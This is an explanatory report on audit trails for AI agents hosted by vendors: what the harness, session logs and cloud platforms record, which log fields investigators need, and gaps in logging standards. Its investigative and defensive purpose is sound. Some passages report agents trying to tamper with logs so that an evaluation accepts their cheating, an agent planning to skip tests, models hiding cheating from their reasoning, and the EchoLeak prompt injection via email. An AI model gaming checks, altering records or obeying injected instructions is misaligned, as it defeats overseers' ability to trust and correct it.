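# Customer access to audit trails when AI agents run on vendor infrastructure

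## How a hosted AI agent runs and who holds the records

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to carry out a task over several steps with little supervision. Depending on its tools, it can search files, run code, update a database or send an email. A hosted agent's model, controlling software or working environment runs on the infrastructure of another company, the vendor. The customer is the organisation that deploys the agent for its own work, and it supplies the task and usually the data. Most of the work and most of the record-keeping happen on the vendor's machines.

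A customer that needs to know what a hosted agent did, perhaps after a data leak or a mistaken payment, depends on records made by other organisations. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) maps who can keep these records. The company that runs an agent has access to all of its inputs and outputs, while the provider of an outside tool sees only the part that concerns its own service. (The paper calls the company that runs the agent the "deployer", a word that elsewhere often means the customer.) Even with this access, a vendor may choose not to store inputs, out of respect for users' privacy, and some vendors offer this option to business customers.

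### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in an accounts department asks a hosted agent to email a supplier about invoice 4471. The prompt goes to the harness on the vendor's servers. The harness is the software around the model that builds its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. It combines the employee's prompt with a system prompt (standing instructions that apply to every session) and any earlier conversation, then sends everything to the model.

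A language model cannot send an email by itself, because it only produces output for other software, called the harness, to act on. To request an action, the model produces a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs. If an employee asks for an email about a supplier's invoice, the model might first request a mailbox search for the supplier's name. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer input back to the model. The loop repeats for opening the invoice and sending the message, and ends when the model produces a final answer for the employee.

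Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes its commercial agent service in *Scaling Managed Agents*. The service keeps the harness, the sandbox and the session separate. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent runs code and edits files, and the session is a log to which the harness adds each event as it happens. When the agent needs an outside system, a proxy fetches the credentials from a secure vault and makes the call. The harness never handles those credentials, so the proxy is another place on the vendor's side that can produce evidence.

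The mail server then carries out the call and may record it in a tool-side log, which is kept by the system the agent acted on. This log can show that a message left a certain account at a certain time, but it does not include the prompt or the agent's earlier steps. If the agent used the employee's own credentials, the entry may look the same as one for a message the employee sent by hand. To make agent activity identifiable, Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which could be as simple as a header marking the request as coming from an agent.

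| Step | Record it can leave | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee sends a prompt | User, time, text of the prompt | The vendor; also the customer, if the prompt passes through its own application |
| The harness builds the model's input | Full input, including system prompt and retrieved documents | Whoever runs the harness |
| The model responds | Output, reasoning trace | The company that runs the model; the harness operator receives the output |
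| The harness carries out a tool call | Tool name, inputs, time, any approval | Whoever runs the harness |
| Code runs in the sandbox | Commands, file changes, network traffic | Whoever runs the sandbox |
| The outside system acts | Tool-side log | The operator of that system: the customer, the vendor or a third company |
| The result returns | Tool result, final answer | Whoever runs the harness |

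The harness is the only component that handles the prompt, the model's outputs and the tool results, so whoever runs it can keep the fullest single record of a session. In most hosted arrangements, the vendor runs it. The vendor may use another company's model, in which case that company holds some of the evidence, and its contract is with the vendor rather than the customer.

Even a full session log may not show what was in the model's input when the agent acted. Anthropic keeps the log separate from the model's context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. The harness may rearrange or trim events before passing them to the model, and in a long session it may replace earlier material with a summary. The log can therefore contain an instruction that was no longer in the model's input at the time of the action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal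 and Chan, 2025) recommends storing the inputs and outputs of each component separately, including the model, the filters and the parsing code. An investigator can then tell whether the model made a mistake or the software around it supplied the wrong material.

### Three hosting arrangements

How much of this the customer can see depends largely on who runs the harness. Three arrangements are common.

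In the simplest arrangement for the customer, the agent is built into a business application. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. According to Microsoft, Copilot first adds relevant material to the user's prompt from the emails, chats and documents that the signed-in user has permission to open, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It then sends the expanded prompt to a language model and returns the response to the application. Microsoft's own software controls this process, and Microsoft says that in Copilot Chat, a companion product, the same software logs each interaction for audit and legal discovery. The customer's administrators see what Microsoft's audit tools display. Microsoft also runs the mailboxes and file stores that the agent draws on, so a customer that compares the agent's log with the tool-side log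 is relying on Microsoft for both.

A vendor-run agent service leaves more of the design to the customer, who chooses the model, instructions and tools, while the vendor runs the loop. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) explains that the company's service stores each session's full event history on Anthropic's servers, where the customer can trace a run step by step. With OpenAI's comparable service, customers can watch events live, retrieve saved items afterwards and export traces, which are structured records of the operations within a run, according to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*. Customers can follow the sequence of actions much more closely than in an office application, but they are still viewing records that the vendor's harness wrote.

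Even when a vendor hosts the agent, the customer can hold some of the evidence. Anthropic lets customers host the sandbox themselves, so the agent's code, files and outgoing network traffic stay in an environment the customer controls. The customer can then record commands and connections as they occur. The harness and the session log remain with Anthropic.

The customer can also build the agent in its own account on a cloud platform. It then writes or installs the harness and decides what the harness logs. Anthropic offers its harness as a software kit for this purpose, and the customer can keep the session data on its own storage and export the monitoring data to its own systems. This approach gives the customer more control but requires more work. On AgentCore, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud, AWS, the platform automatically generates session metrics such as counts and timings.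 According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*, customers must complete a one-time set-up before they can view metrics and traces, and must add logging to the agent's code if they want more detail. A customer that skips those steps may have few records to examine after an incident.

A customer that builds its own harness still cannot see inside the model. The model usually runs on a vendor's machines, so the customer can log only what the vendor returns from it. The cloud company also controls the hardware and the platform's own logging.

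### Audit logs, transcripts and reasoning traces

Vendors use the word "log" for records with very different contents. If a customer asks whether an agent "has logging", the vendor may truthfully say yes but mean the least informative of these records.

An audit log is a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations, according to the *audit log* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each record identifies who or what acted, the action and the object. For the invoice request, an entry might give the date, 10:14 UTC, the employee's user name, the operation "agent interaction", the file "invoice-4471.pdf" and a conversation number. Microsoft's audit records for Copilot similarly identify the user, the time and place of the interaction, and the files or sites that the agent accessed to produce its response.

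A transcript is the sequence of prompts, responses, tool calls and tool results in one session. In the same example, it would include the employee's exact request, the text of the emails the search returned, the recipient and wording of the outgoing message, and the mail server's confirmation. The audit log may contain none of this. In Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product that customers use to build their own agents, the audit entry contains only metadata and a thread identifier, and Microsoft stores the chat text separately. An organisation could therefore export every audit entry and still be unable to read its employees' instructions to the agent.

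A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model produces while working towards an answer or an action. For the invoice, the trace might read, "The invoice gives one address and last week's email gives another. The email is more recent, so I will use that one." If the email was forged, all three records matter. In the audit log, the interaction and the file both look ordinary. The transcript contains the forged email and shows where the message went, but only the trace gives a stated reason for choosing the address in the forged email.

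Customers rarely receive a model's reasoning in full. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can request a summary written by a different model, but on Anthropic's recent models the field is empty by default. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software must send back unchanged in conversations that use tools. The customer may therefore have the complete trace on its own disks without being able to read it. The restriction also applies when customers use the models through a cloud platform. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the rest.

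### Four questions of verification

To verify what a hosted agent did, a customer has to establish whether they can see the record, whether it is complete, whether it is unaltered, and whether it explains why the agent acted. Vendors' documentation tends to cover the first question at length, and customers can easily mistake a detailed screen of events for an answer to all four.

Seeing a record means being able to obtain it in readable form, whoever stores it. By this definition, the customer cannot see the encrypted reasoning trace, despite holding a copy. Outsiders can read some other records only by going to the vendor. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent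 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI could redact the published report, though the investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. The incident occurred in OpenAI's own operations rather than a customer's deployment, but the records were in the same place as a customer's would be.

A visible record can still have gaps. OpenAI's agent service shows customers the commands that an agent ran but, according to its documentation, does not report whether it cut a command's output short. A reader therefore cannot tell from the record whether the output is complete. Copilot Studio does not log some channels, so a lack of entries does not prove that the agent was inactive. Gaps are less harmful where the vendor marks them. Anthropic's *Events*, the reference for its session log, includes a placeholder for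 content that the company has withheld, so an investigator can at least see that something was there.

A log that was complete when the harness wrote it can still be changed later. Anthropic describes its session log as append-only, meaning that the system adds entries and does not rewrite old ones. The customer cannot confirm this by reading the log, since an edited log and an untouched one can look identical. Changes could also come from the agents themselves, not only from the vendor's staff. Greenblatt (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make an evaluation's scoring system accept their cheating. Even proof that nobody has changed a log since its creation would not show that the harness recorded every event.

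Why the agent acted is the hardest of the four to settle, because a complete and unaltered transcript can fit more than one explanation. In EchoLeak, for example, a vulnerability researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, hidden instructions in an email could make the agent reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The two faults need different repairs, and the public advisories did not contain enough information to tell which had occurred. Ezell and colleagues would want the email as the agent received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the reasoning traces, and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

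Reasoning traces help with this question, sometimes a great deal. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought plainly showed its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests. They also caution that the stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. A customer who receives only a summary is a further step removed from that process. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that allow overseers to catch an agent's misbehaviour. They found many of those properties weakening, some faster than they had expected.

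Establishing a cause may then require more than records. METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has listed what independent investigators would need for a thorough inquiry into incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that the list includes complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, interview the developer's staff and search the training data for similar cases.

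## Deciding which log fields an investigation needs

An investigator reading a hosted agent's log needs to establish who asked for the work, which agent and version did it, and with whose permission. They also need to know what the agent read, what it did, and what changed as a result. Working out why it acted as it did usually takes the longest.

Suppose the email about invoice 4471 went to a fraudster. The employee may have typed the wrong address, the agent may have misread the invoice, or someone may have planted a false address in the mailbox. Each cause needs a different fix, and the evidence for each is in a different log field: the employee's prompt, the invoice as the agent received it, or the email that the mailbox search returned.

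An early proposal, by Chan and colleagues in 2024, set out options for activity logs without prescribing a list of fields. It described the logs as records of certain inputs and outputs, with a level of detail that depends on the purpose, the privacy risk and the cost of storage. The researchers suggested separate logs for tool use, internal reasoning and memory management, because different readers need different ones. They also observed that the log of the company running the agent better shows how a tool affected the agent, while the tool provider's log may better show the tool's own effects. A year later, two of these researchers and a third worked out which records help to establish which causes.

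### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues draw on accident investigation for their framework. Aviation investigators use a classification that traces an accident from the unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. Ezell and colleagues treat an agent incident as a similar chain, with three types of cause.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, its training methods, its system prompt and the code of its harness. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The month before, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes that had looked beneficial individually may have done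 harm in combination. Such a fault can affect many customers at once, and the vendor holds most of the evidence for it.

Contextual factors are the circumstances of a particular use: how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that looks up a shopper's past orders before giving advice. When a rate limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone who reads only the final answer, and not the tool's error message about the rate limit, might blame the model.

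Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task. The agent may miss information, misunderstand it, choose a bad action or execute its chosen action wrongly. In the invoice case, it might overlook the address on the invoice, take a forged email for a genuine one, prefer the newer address without checking it, or copy the right address incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use the term for errors observable in an agent's outputs and behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

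System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, and one incident can easily involve all three. If a forged email reaches the mailbox, the harness has no filter for it, and the model treats it as genuine, then an investigator who stops at "the model was fooled" will leave the harness without a filter.

### What evidence separates the causes

To tell the causes apart, Ezell and colleagues call for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Their main table divides these into 18 items and marks which type of cause each can help identify. User prompts and outside information, such as web pages, can help identify contextual factors. So can all the information about tools, including their versions, access requirements, stored data and errors. Logs from the harness's components can help identify system factors, as can change logs, which record what the developer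 altered in each new version.

The model's reasoning traces, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps and identifiers are the only parts of the activity log relevant to all three types. The system's configuration and access to the model are also relevant to all three, mainly because they let an investigator rerun the incident.

Those marks make more sense as a guide to where each item is the most direct evidence, and a customer should not use them to decide which fields to drop. For example, the table does not connect user prompts or outside information with cognitive errors, but an investigator needs the invoice to conclude that an agent misread it.

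The framework also separates what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep in case an investigator asks. A report can contain redacted logs, the exact model and system version, and a description of each tool. The company should keep the complete inputs and outputs and the details of each tool interaction, including what the agent attempted, what the tool returned, whose credentials gave it access, and the tool's state before, during and after (the contents of a shopping cart, for instance). Some relevant information never enters an activity log. For example, a log of browser snapshots may not show that someone accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Other facts, such as the permissions and accounts that a user gave the agent, may be in the customer's own records.

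The paper's worked example is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, for which public information was incomplete in every category. The system factors included Copilot's harness, which neither filtered out the malicious email nor stopped confidential data from leaving. Microsoft had not published the harness's design, so outsiders could not fully determine its limitations. The contextual factor was a malicious request in an inbox that Copilot could read, but it remained poorly understood which wordings would trigger the failure. The public advisories also did not settle what the cognitive error was.

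Microsoft fixed the vulnerability, but without the logs and a record of what the fix changed, an outsider cannot judge whether a differently worded email would still get through. The logs would need to include the decision of any filter that examined the email.

The framework is a reasoned proposal. Ezell and colleagues did not test it by giving investigators logs with different fields removed and counting how many causes they found, and their analysis of EchoLeak identifies missing records that they could not consult. They acknowledge that their list of causes is incomplete, especially for specialised fields of work, and that understanding of why agents fail is still limited. A customer can cite the framework as a good reason to ask for a field, but it does not measure how often having that field lets investigators determine the cause.

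### A field list for hosted agents

The table below applies the framework to a hosted agent. Which fields are minimum and which are desirable is a matter of judgement. We classed a field as minimum if an investigator would need it to establish who made the request, what information the agent had or what the agent did.

| Field | Question answered | What is lost without it | Sensitivity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
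| Session identifier | Which events belong together? | Events from simultaneous sessions become mixed | Low | Minimum |
| Parent-agent identifier | Which agent delegated this work? | A sub-agent's actions have no visible origin | Low | Minimum where agents can start other agents |
| Tool-call identifier | Which result belongs to which request? | Matching the vendor's log to the tool-side log becomes guesswork | Low | Minimum |
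| User identity | Who asked? | The request could have come from any employee | Medium: personal data | Minimum |
| Agent identity and version | Which agent acted, and how was it set up? | A change in set-up looks like a change in behaviour | Low | Minimum |
| Credential and permissions used | With whose permission? | The agent's action looks like the employee's own | Medium; never log the secret itself | Minimum |
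| Model version | Which model produced the action? | Nobody can link the incident to a model update or rerun it properly | Low | Minimum |
| System-prompt version | Which standing instructions applied? | An instruction at fault may have disappeared by the time anyone looks | Low for the version, higher for the text | Minimum |
| User's prompt | What did the user ask for? | A bad request and a misread request look the same | High | Minimum |
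| Retrieved content | What did the agent read? | Hidden instructions leave no evidence | High | Minimum |
| Full tool inputs | What did the agent do? | Recipients, amounts and commands are missing | High | Minimum |
| Full tool results and errors | What happened, and what did the agent learn? | A failed action may pass for a successful one | High | Minimum |
| Approvals | Did a person agree, and to what? | Responsibility for the action stays in dispute | Medium | Minimum where actions need approval |
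| Synchronised time | In what order did things happen? | Cause and effect may appear reversed | Low | Minimum |
| Complete model input at each step | What was in the context window? | Trimmed or summarised material goes unnoticed | High | Desirable |
| Filter decisions | Did a safeguard examine this? | A missing safeguard and a failed one look the same | Medium | Desirable |
| State before and after | What changed? | The investigator must infer the change from the command | Varies | Desirable |
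| Run settings, such as temperature and seed | Can anyone repeat the run? | Reruns differ for unknown reasons | Low | Desirable |
| Reasoning trace | Why did the agent act? | The agent's own stated reason is missing | High | Desirable |

Parent-agent identifiers are easy to overlook. Chan and colleagues noted that an agent can call copies of itself to handle parts of a task, and that each copy may malfunction or be attacked separately. In 2024 they knew of no method to determine when an agent had created a sub-agent. The harness should record the parent agent's identifier when it starts a sub-agent, because an investigator may be unable to reconstruct that link later.

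For content the agent retrieved, the log needs more than a file name. Web pages change and employees edit documents, so the file an investigator opens in March may differ from the version the agent read in January. Keeping a copy is safest. If that costs too much, the log can hold a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. An investigator can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but not to recover a lost document.

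For each approval, the log should include what the approver saw on screen. If the screen showed only the supplier's name, an employee who clicked "yes" did not necessarily agree to the use of an unfamiliar email address.

Clock errors can make events appear in the wrong order when an investigator compares logs from two systems. If the mail server's clock runs 90 seconds behind the vendor's, the server's entry for a message may have an earlier timestamp than the tool call that sent it. Both systems should record time in UTC, to a fraction of a second, and someone should know how far apart their clocks are.

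The most informative fields also tend to be the most sensitive, because prompts, retrieved documents and tool results contain whatever the customer's staff were working on. One option is to store this content separately and put only a reference to it in the main log, so that more people can be allowed to read the sequence of events without seeing the content. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting both the number of records a reader receives and the amount of detail. For example, an investigator might have to name specific records and give a compelling reason before seeing them.

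An invented record of the moment when the agent sent the email might contain the following:

```
event:             tool call
started:           2026-11-17 10:14:32.418 UTC
finished:          2026-11-17 10:14:33.102 UTC
clock error:       under 50 milliseconds
session:           ses-7f21
parent agent:      none (the user started the session)
tool call:         call-5c08
user:              m.okafor
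agent:             accounts-assistant, version 14
model:             example-model, version 2026-10-02
system prompt:     version 9
user prompt:       stored as item p-310
tool:              send_email, version 3.2
credential:        delegated access to m.okafor's mailbox
permissions:       read mail, send mail
content read:      invoice-4471.pdf (hash 9a3c...)
                   email msg-20881 (hash b60e...)
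tool inputs:       to: billing@northfie1d.example
                   subject: Query about invoice 4471
                   body: stored as item b-772
approval:          m.okafor, 10:14:29.870 UTC
approval screen:   "Send email to Northfield Supplies?"
result:            accepted by mail server, message a81f
error:             none
```

The address has the digit 1 where the supplier's name has the letter l. An investigator can open email msg-20881 to see whether the address came from there, and use message a81f to find the matching entry on the mail server. They can also confirm that the approval screen never displayed the address. The record does not show why the agent used the emailed address instead of the one on the invoice.

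### Reasoning traces as evidence

A reasoning trace might fill that gap. If, according to the trace, the agent compared two addresses and chose the more recent one, the investigator can set aside the possibility that it overlooked the invoice and look into where the email came from. Ezell and colleagues note that a trace can also contain a false assumption that tool calls alone may not reveal.

A trace is much weaker as proof of a cause, because an agent's stated reasoning can differ from its actual process. Ezell and colleagues base this caution on a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. In the invoice case, the forged email might also have contained the sentence "Our old address no longer works." That sentence could have influenced the agent's choice even though the agent mentioned only the date in its trace. A customer who believed the trace would tell the agent to stop favouring recent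 emails, and the next forgery could succeed by other means.

Training can make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model heavily for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. Customers rarely know what penalties a vendor used in training. An innocent-looking trace is therefore only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, though a trace that sets out a plan to deceive is still a strong reason to investigate. The UK AI Security Institute has found that agents are becoming harder to monitor, which is a reason for extra care with recent models.

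An investigator can test a stated reason by restoring everything the model had received before the tool call and running that step several times, since a model's output can vary between runs. The investigator then removes the suspicious sentence from the forged email and repeats the runs. If the agent now usually picks the address on the invoice, the sentence influenced its choice, regardless of the reason recorded in the trace. The same model version must still be available for this test, and the log must contain the complete model input, the version numbers and the run settings. Those fields may be more useful to an investigator than the trace.

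If a vendor supplies the agent's reasoning, the log should record whether the text is the model's own or a summary and, if it is a summary, which model wrote it. Otherwise, an investigator cannot tell whether an omission comes from the agent or the summariser.

### How current logging standards compare

Most of these fields already have standard names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, and its *Gen AI* lists fields for the conversation, the agent and its version, the system instructions and the retrieved documents. It also has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that responded, and fields for each tool call's identifier, inputs and result.

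A field with a standard name may still be left empty. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* always requires only two fields in the record of an agent run, the type of operation and the name of the AI provider. The agent's version and the conversation identifier are required only when available. Prompts, outputs and system instructions are "opt-in", so a log can follow the conventions without recording what the employee asked. OpenTelemetry also warns that prompts and outputs are likely to contain personal data. The conventions were marked "Development" and have since moved to a separate repository, so a customer should check the current requirements.

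Even the content fields have gaps. According to OpenTelemetry, an entry for a retrieved document should contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, so it may omit the document's text. Logging software may also offer a way to shorten recorded messages. The generative AI list has no field for the human user, an approval or a parent agent, although OpenTelemetry's general format can link an operation to the one that started it.

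Security teams often use a different format, the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), which gives events from many products a common structure. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, introduced a set of AI fields, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. lmodel's *AiOperationProfile*, a third-party copy of a later development version, contains only two objects, one for the model and one for the message's context. These can accompany records of API calls, database activity and running processes. In Tenzir's *message context*, a reference page from a security-data company, the context object covers the session, the application, the service, the role of the AI and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The object has no field for the text of a prompt, the inputs to a tool or an approval.

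The wider framework can hold more than these two objects. According to *OCSF explained*, a guest article in VentureBeat, OCSF versions 1.5 to 1.7 help security teams trace an assistant's tool calls step by step. A customer assessing a vendor's OCSF export should therefore look at whole records, including the general fields for users, operations and results.

*AOS tracing with OCSF*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives example records of an agent's activity. It puts the tool's inputs, the agent's steps and its reasoning in a block labelled "unmapped", outside the standard fields. Security software can store that block but may need custom rules to search it. In the examples, the user field contains the agent, and no human user appears. The database query has a question mark where the customer's number should be, and the result reads only "Query executed successfully". Although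 these are illustrations, a company that used them as a template would know that its agent had looked up a customer, but not which one.

Microsoft's agent schema for Sentinel, its security-monitoring product, handles identity better. Version 0.1.0 has fields for the human user, a source agent, a target agent, and details of the agent's "thought process". Nearly all of them are optional. The schema has no dedicated field for tool inputs, which would have to go into a general field for the original request.

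The table compares only the dedicated fields, since most formats also allow free-form additions.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | OCSF's AI profile | Microsoft Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session identifier | When available | Recommended | Optional |
| Human user | None in the AI list | None added | Optional |
| Agent version | When available | None added | None |
| Parent agent | None in the AI list | None added | Source and target agents |
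| Tool inputs and results | Yes | None added | General fields only |
| Retrieved content | Identifier and score; text not required | None added | None |
| System prompt | Text is opt-in; no version field | None added | None |
| Approval | None in the AI list | None added | None |
| Reasoning text | No separate field | None added | Optional |

None of the three has a dedicated field for a human approval or for the version of the system prompt, so a customer that needs either will have to ask for it to be added. An investigation may also need to link activity across sessions. *AI Security Events*, a December 2025 proposal, describes an agent that gathers customer data through several tool calls over three days. No single call touches anything sensitive, but the combined data reveals confidential business information. Session identifiers alone would not connect those calls, so the user and agent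 identifiers must stay the same from one session to the next. The proposal is in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it is an individual draft without the authority of a standard.

A vendor that supports OpenTelemetry or OCSF uses a standard log format but may still leave some fields empty. To find out which fields the vendor fills, a customer can ask for the complete record of one real run that includes a retrieved document, an approval and a failed tool call.

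## Checking what cloud platforms log by default

A customer that builds an agent in its own cloud account can check much of the agent's record itself, because the cloud platform delivers its logs to that account. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure record changes to an account automatically, but most logs of an agent's actual work start only when the customer turns them on, so how much it can find after an incident depends on what it turned on beforehand.

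The logs go to whoever holds the cloud account. If a software company runs an invoicing agent on AWS and sells it to other businesses, AWS delivers the logs to the software company. Those businesses see only what the software company passes on.

### Management events and data events on AWS

AWS CloudTrail records requests to the other AWS services in an account and sorts most of them into two types of event. A management event usually records a change to a service's settings, such as creating an agent. A data event records an operation on a service's contents, such as reading a stored file or giving an agent a task.

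According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*, every AWS account has CloudTrail from the start, and the customer can search the past 90 days of management events for free. The history contains no data events. Each search covers one account and one region (a geographical group of data centres), so an investigator has to search twice if the agent works in two regions. To keep events longer, the customer can create a trail, which copies them to the customer's own storage. A trail can also add cryptographic checks against later tampering. To record data events, the customer has to select them by type and pay extra.

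On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for building with AI models, creating an agent is a management event, while every call to an agent is a data event, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. By default, a customer can therefore find out who created its accounts assistant but not who asked it to email a supplier. Searches of the agent's document collection and checks by a guardrail, a filter that blocks unwanted content, are also data events. The customer must turn on logging for each of these separately.

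A customer that writes its own harness usually calls the model directly, and whether CloudTrail logs those calls by default depends on the network address the harness uses. At bedrock-runtime, CloudTrail records the main types of model call as management events, free of charge. A second address, bedrock-mantle, accepts requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's software development kits. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes model calls there as data events, which CloudTrail does not log by default. A developer who moves an application from bedrock-runtime to bedrock-mantle can therefore lose the free logs without noticing. Security searches that look only for bedrock-runtime events will also miss all activity at bedrock-mantle.

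Even a complete set of these entries contains little about the agent's work. AWS's sample entry for a model call gives the user's name, the time, the sender's network address and the model. It contains no prompt, and the response field is empty. An investigator could tell that someone used m.okafor's credentials to call a model at 10:14, but not what the request was about.

The entries also need careful reading. When a model streams its answer piece by piece, CloudTrail writes one event for the request and another when the answer is complete, so counting both overstates the number of calls. If several guardrails examine the same request, the entry lists their findings but not which guardrail produced each one. To check whether a particular guardrail worked, an investigator will need that guardrail's own trace.

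### Where AWS puts prompts, responses and traces

To read prompts and responses, a Bedrock customer has to turn on a separate feature called model invocation logging, which is off by default. It then records the request and response for each supported call, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. The records go to storage in the customer's own account.

For an agent, this record is very useful because the request contains the complete model input at that step. In the invoice case, an investigator could see whether the forged email was still in that input when the agent chose the address.

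Customers should check for gaps in the feature in advance. The setting applies to one region at a time and does not capture calls through bedrock-mantle. A customer that uses that address with default settings has neither the CloudTrail entry nor the text of the call.

Long inputs can also be missing from the logs. A log entry holds up to 100 KB of input, and anything larger goes to S3, Amazon's file storage, as a separate file. A customer that sends its logs only to CloudWatch, the AWS monitoring service, needs to name an S3 location to keep these files. An agent that has read several long documents can exceed 100 KB, so the sessions with the most input are the most likely to have incomplete logs.

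Each entry identifies the AWS role that made the call. If the harness uses one role for all employees, the entries will not show which employee made the request. The harness can add its own tags to each call, such as the employee's user name and the session identifier, and AWS stores them in the entry.

Invocation logging records separate exchanges with a model, which an investigator may have to piece together into a session. AgentCore traces piece together more of the session, but they need the set-up described earlier, as do several of the logs. According to AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*, the service automatically creates a place for the agent's own runtime logs, but not for logs from the agent's memory or from the gateway that connects it to outside tools. AWS supplies no logs by default for the built-in tools, which let an agent run code and browse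 the web.

In *I tried out the new feature where Amazon Bedrock AgentCore trace spans*, Jinno (2026), a cloud consultant, tested what a working trace contains. Jinno gave an agent an addition tool that rejected numbers above 1,000, then asked the agent for 2,000 plus 500. The tool failed, and the agent explained that the tool could not handle such large numbers but still gave the answer, 2,500. Starting from an error message, Jinno used the trace's identifier to find the user's question, the inputs the model had chosen for the tool and the error the tool returned.

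That covers most of the tool-call fields listed in the previous section. But Jinno used an AWS template that included the monitoring library, and the deployment tool turned on tracing automatically. A customer that sets up its agent another way has to add the library and turn on tracing itself. Jinno had also added the error message to the tool's code by hand.

The test followed a change that AWS announced in July 2026. AWS now stores each new agent's traces in that agent's own log group (the folder that holds its logs), while older agents share one log group across the account. This lets a customer give an investigator access to one agent's traces without exposing the prompts sent to others. Jinno points out that deleting the agent does not delete these logs, so prompts can remain in the account long afterward.

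### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud and Azure separate settings from contents in a similar way. The defaults described here are from 2025, and both companies revise them, so a customer should confirm them in its own account.

Google's Admin Activity logs record changes to settings. Customers cannot switch them off, and Google keeps them for 400 days. Data Access logs record reads and writes of the customer's data. On Vertex AI, Google's platform for building with AI models, they include requests to a model. Google leaves these logs off by default for almost every service because they can grow very large. If a customer turns them on, Google keeps them for 30 days unless the customer chooses a longer period. They do not contain the prompt, so a customer who wants to record it has to turn on request-response logging, which copies all or a sample of the exchanges to a database table.

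Azure's activity log records changes to an account's resources, and Azure keeps each entry for 90 days. Activity within those resources goes into resource logs, which Azure collects only after the customer creates a diagnostic setting and chooses where to send them. For OpenAI's models on Azure, these logs include the time, operation, model and duration, but not the prompts or responses. A customer that wants those can route its calls through a gateway that records them, or add tracing to the agent's code.

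### Access by the provider's own staff

A cloud provider's employees can sometimes access customer data too, for instance while fixing a fault. Google offers a separate log of this access, called Access Transparency, which the customer has to enable. Each entry gives the time, the resource, the employee's country and a reason, such as a support case.

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer's administrator approve or refuse access when a Microsoft engineer needs the customer's data to resolve a support request. On Azure, the activity log then records the access request and the decision.

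Both schemes have large exceptions. Access Transparency covers only certain services and omits access by automated systems, access that the customer allowed through ordinary permissions, and cases where the law prohibits Google from telling the customer. Lockbox does not apply to emergencies such as a major outage, to legal demands for data, or to an engineer who accidentally sees customer data while working on the platform.

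For agents, the exception for automated systems is probably the most important, because a hosted agent is an automated system, and so is any filter that scans its transcripts for abuse. If a filter flags a transcript and an employee opens it, the customer might receive a log entry for the employee's access, provided the scheme covers that product, but would receive none for the filter's. In both schemes, the provider writes the record of its own staff's actions, and the customer usually has no second record to compare it with.

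The table summarises the defaults on the three platforms.

| Log | On by default? | Default retention | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS management events | Yes | 90 days | Users with permission in the customer's account |
| AWS data events, including agent calls | No; extra charge | None until the customer sets up storage | Users with access to that storage |
| Bedrock prompts and responses | No | The customer decides | Users with access to the chosen storage |
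| AgentCore runtime logs | Yes | No expiry unless the customer sets one | Users with access to the agent's log group |
| AgentCore traces | No; some deployment tools turn them on | No expiry unless the customer sets one | Users with access to the log group |
| Google Admin Activity | Yes; customers cannot disable it | 400 days | Users with a log-viewing role |
| Google Data Access | No, for almost all services | 30 days | Users with a more restricted log-viewing role |
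| Google Access Transparency | No | 400 days | Users with the same restricted role |
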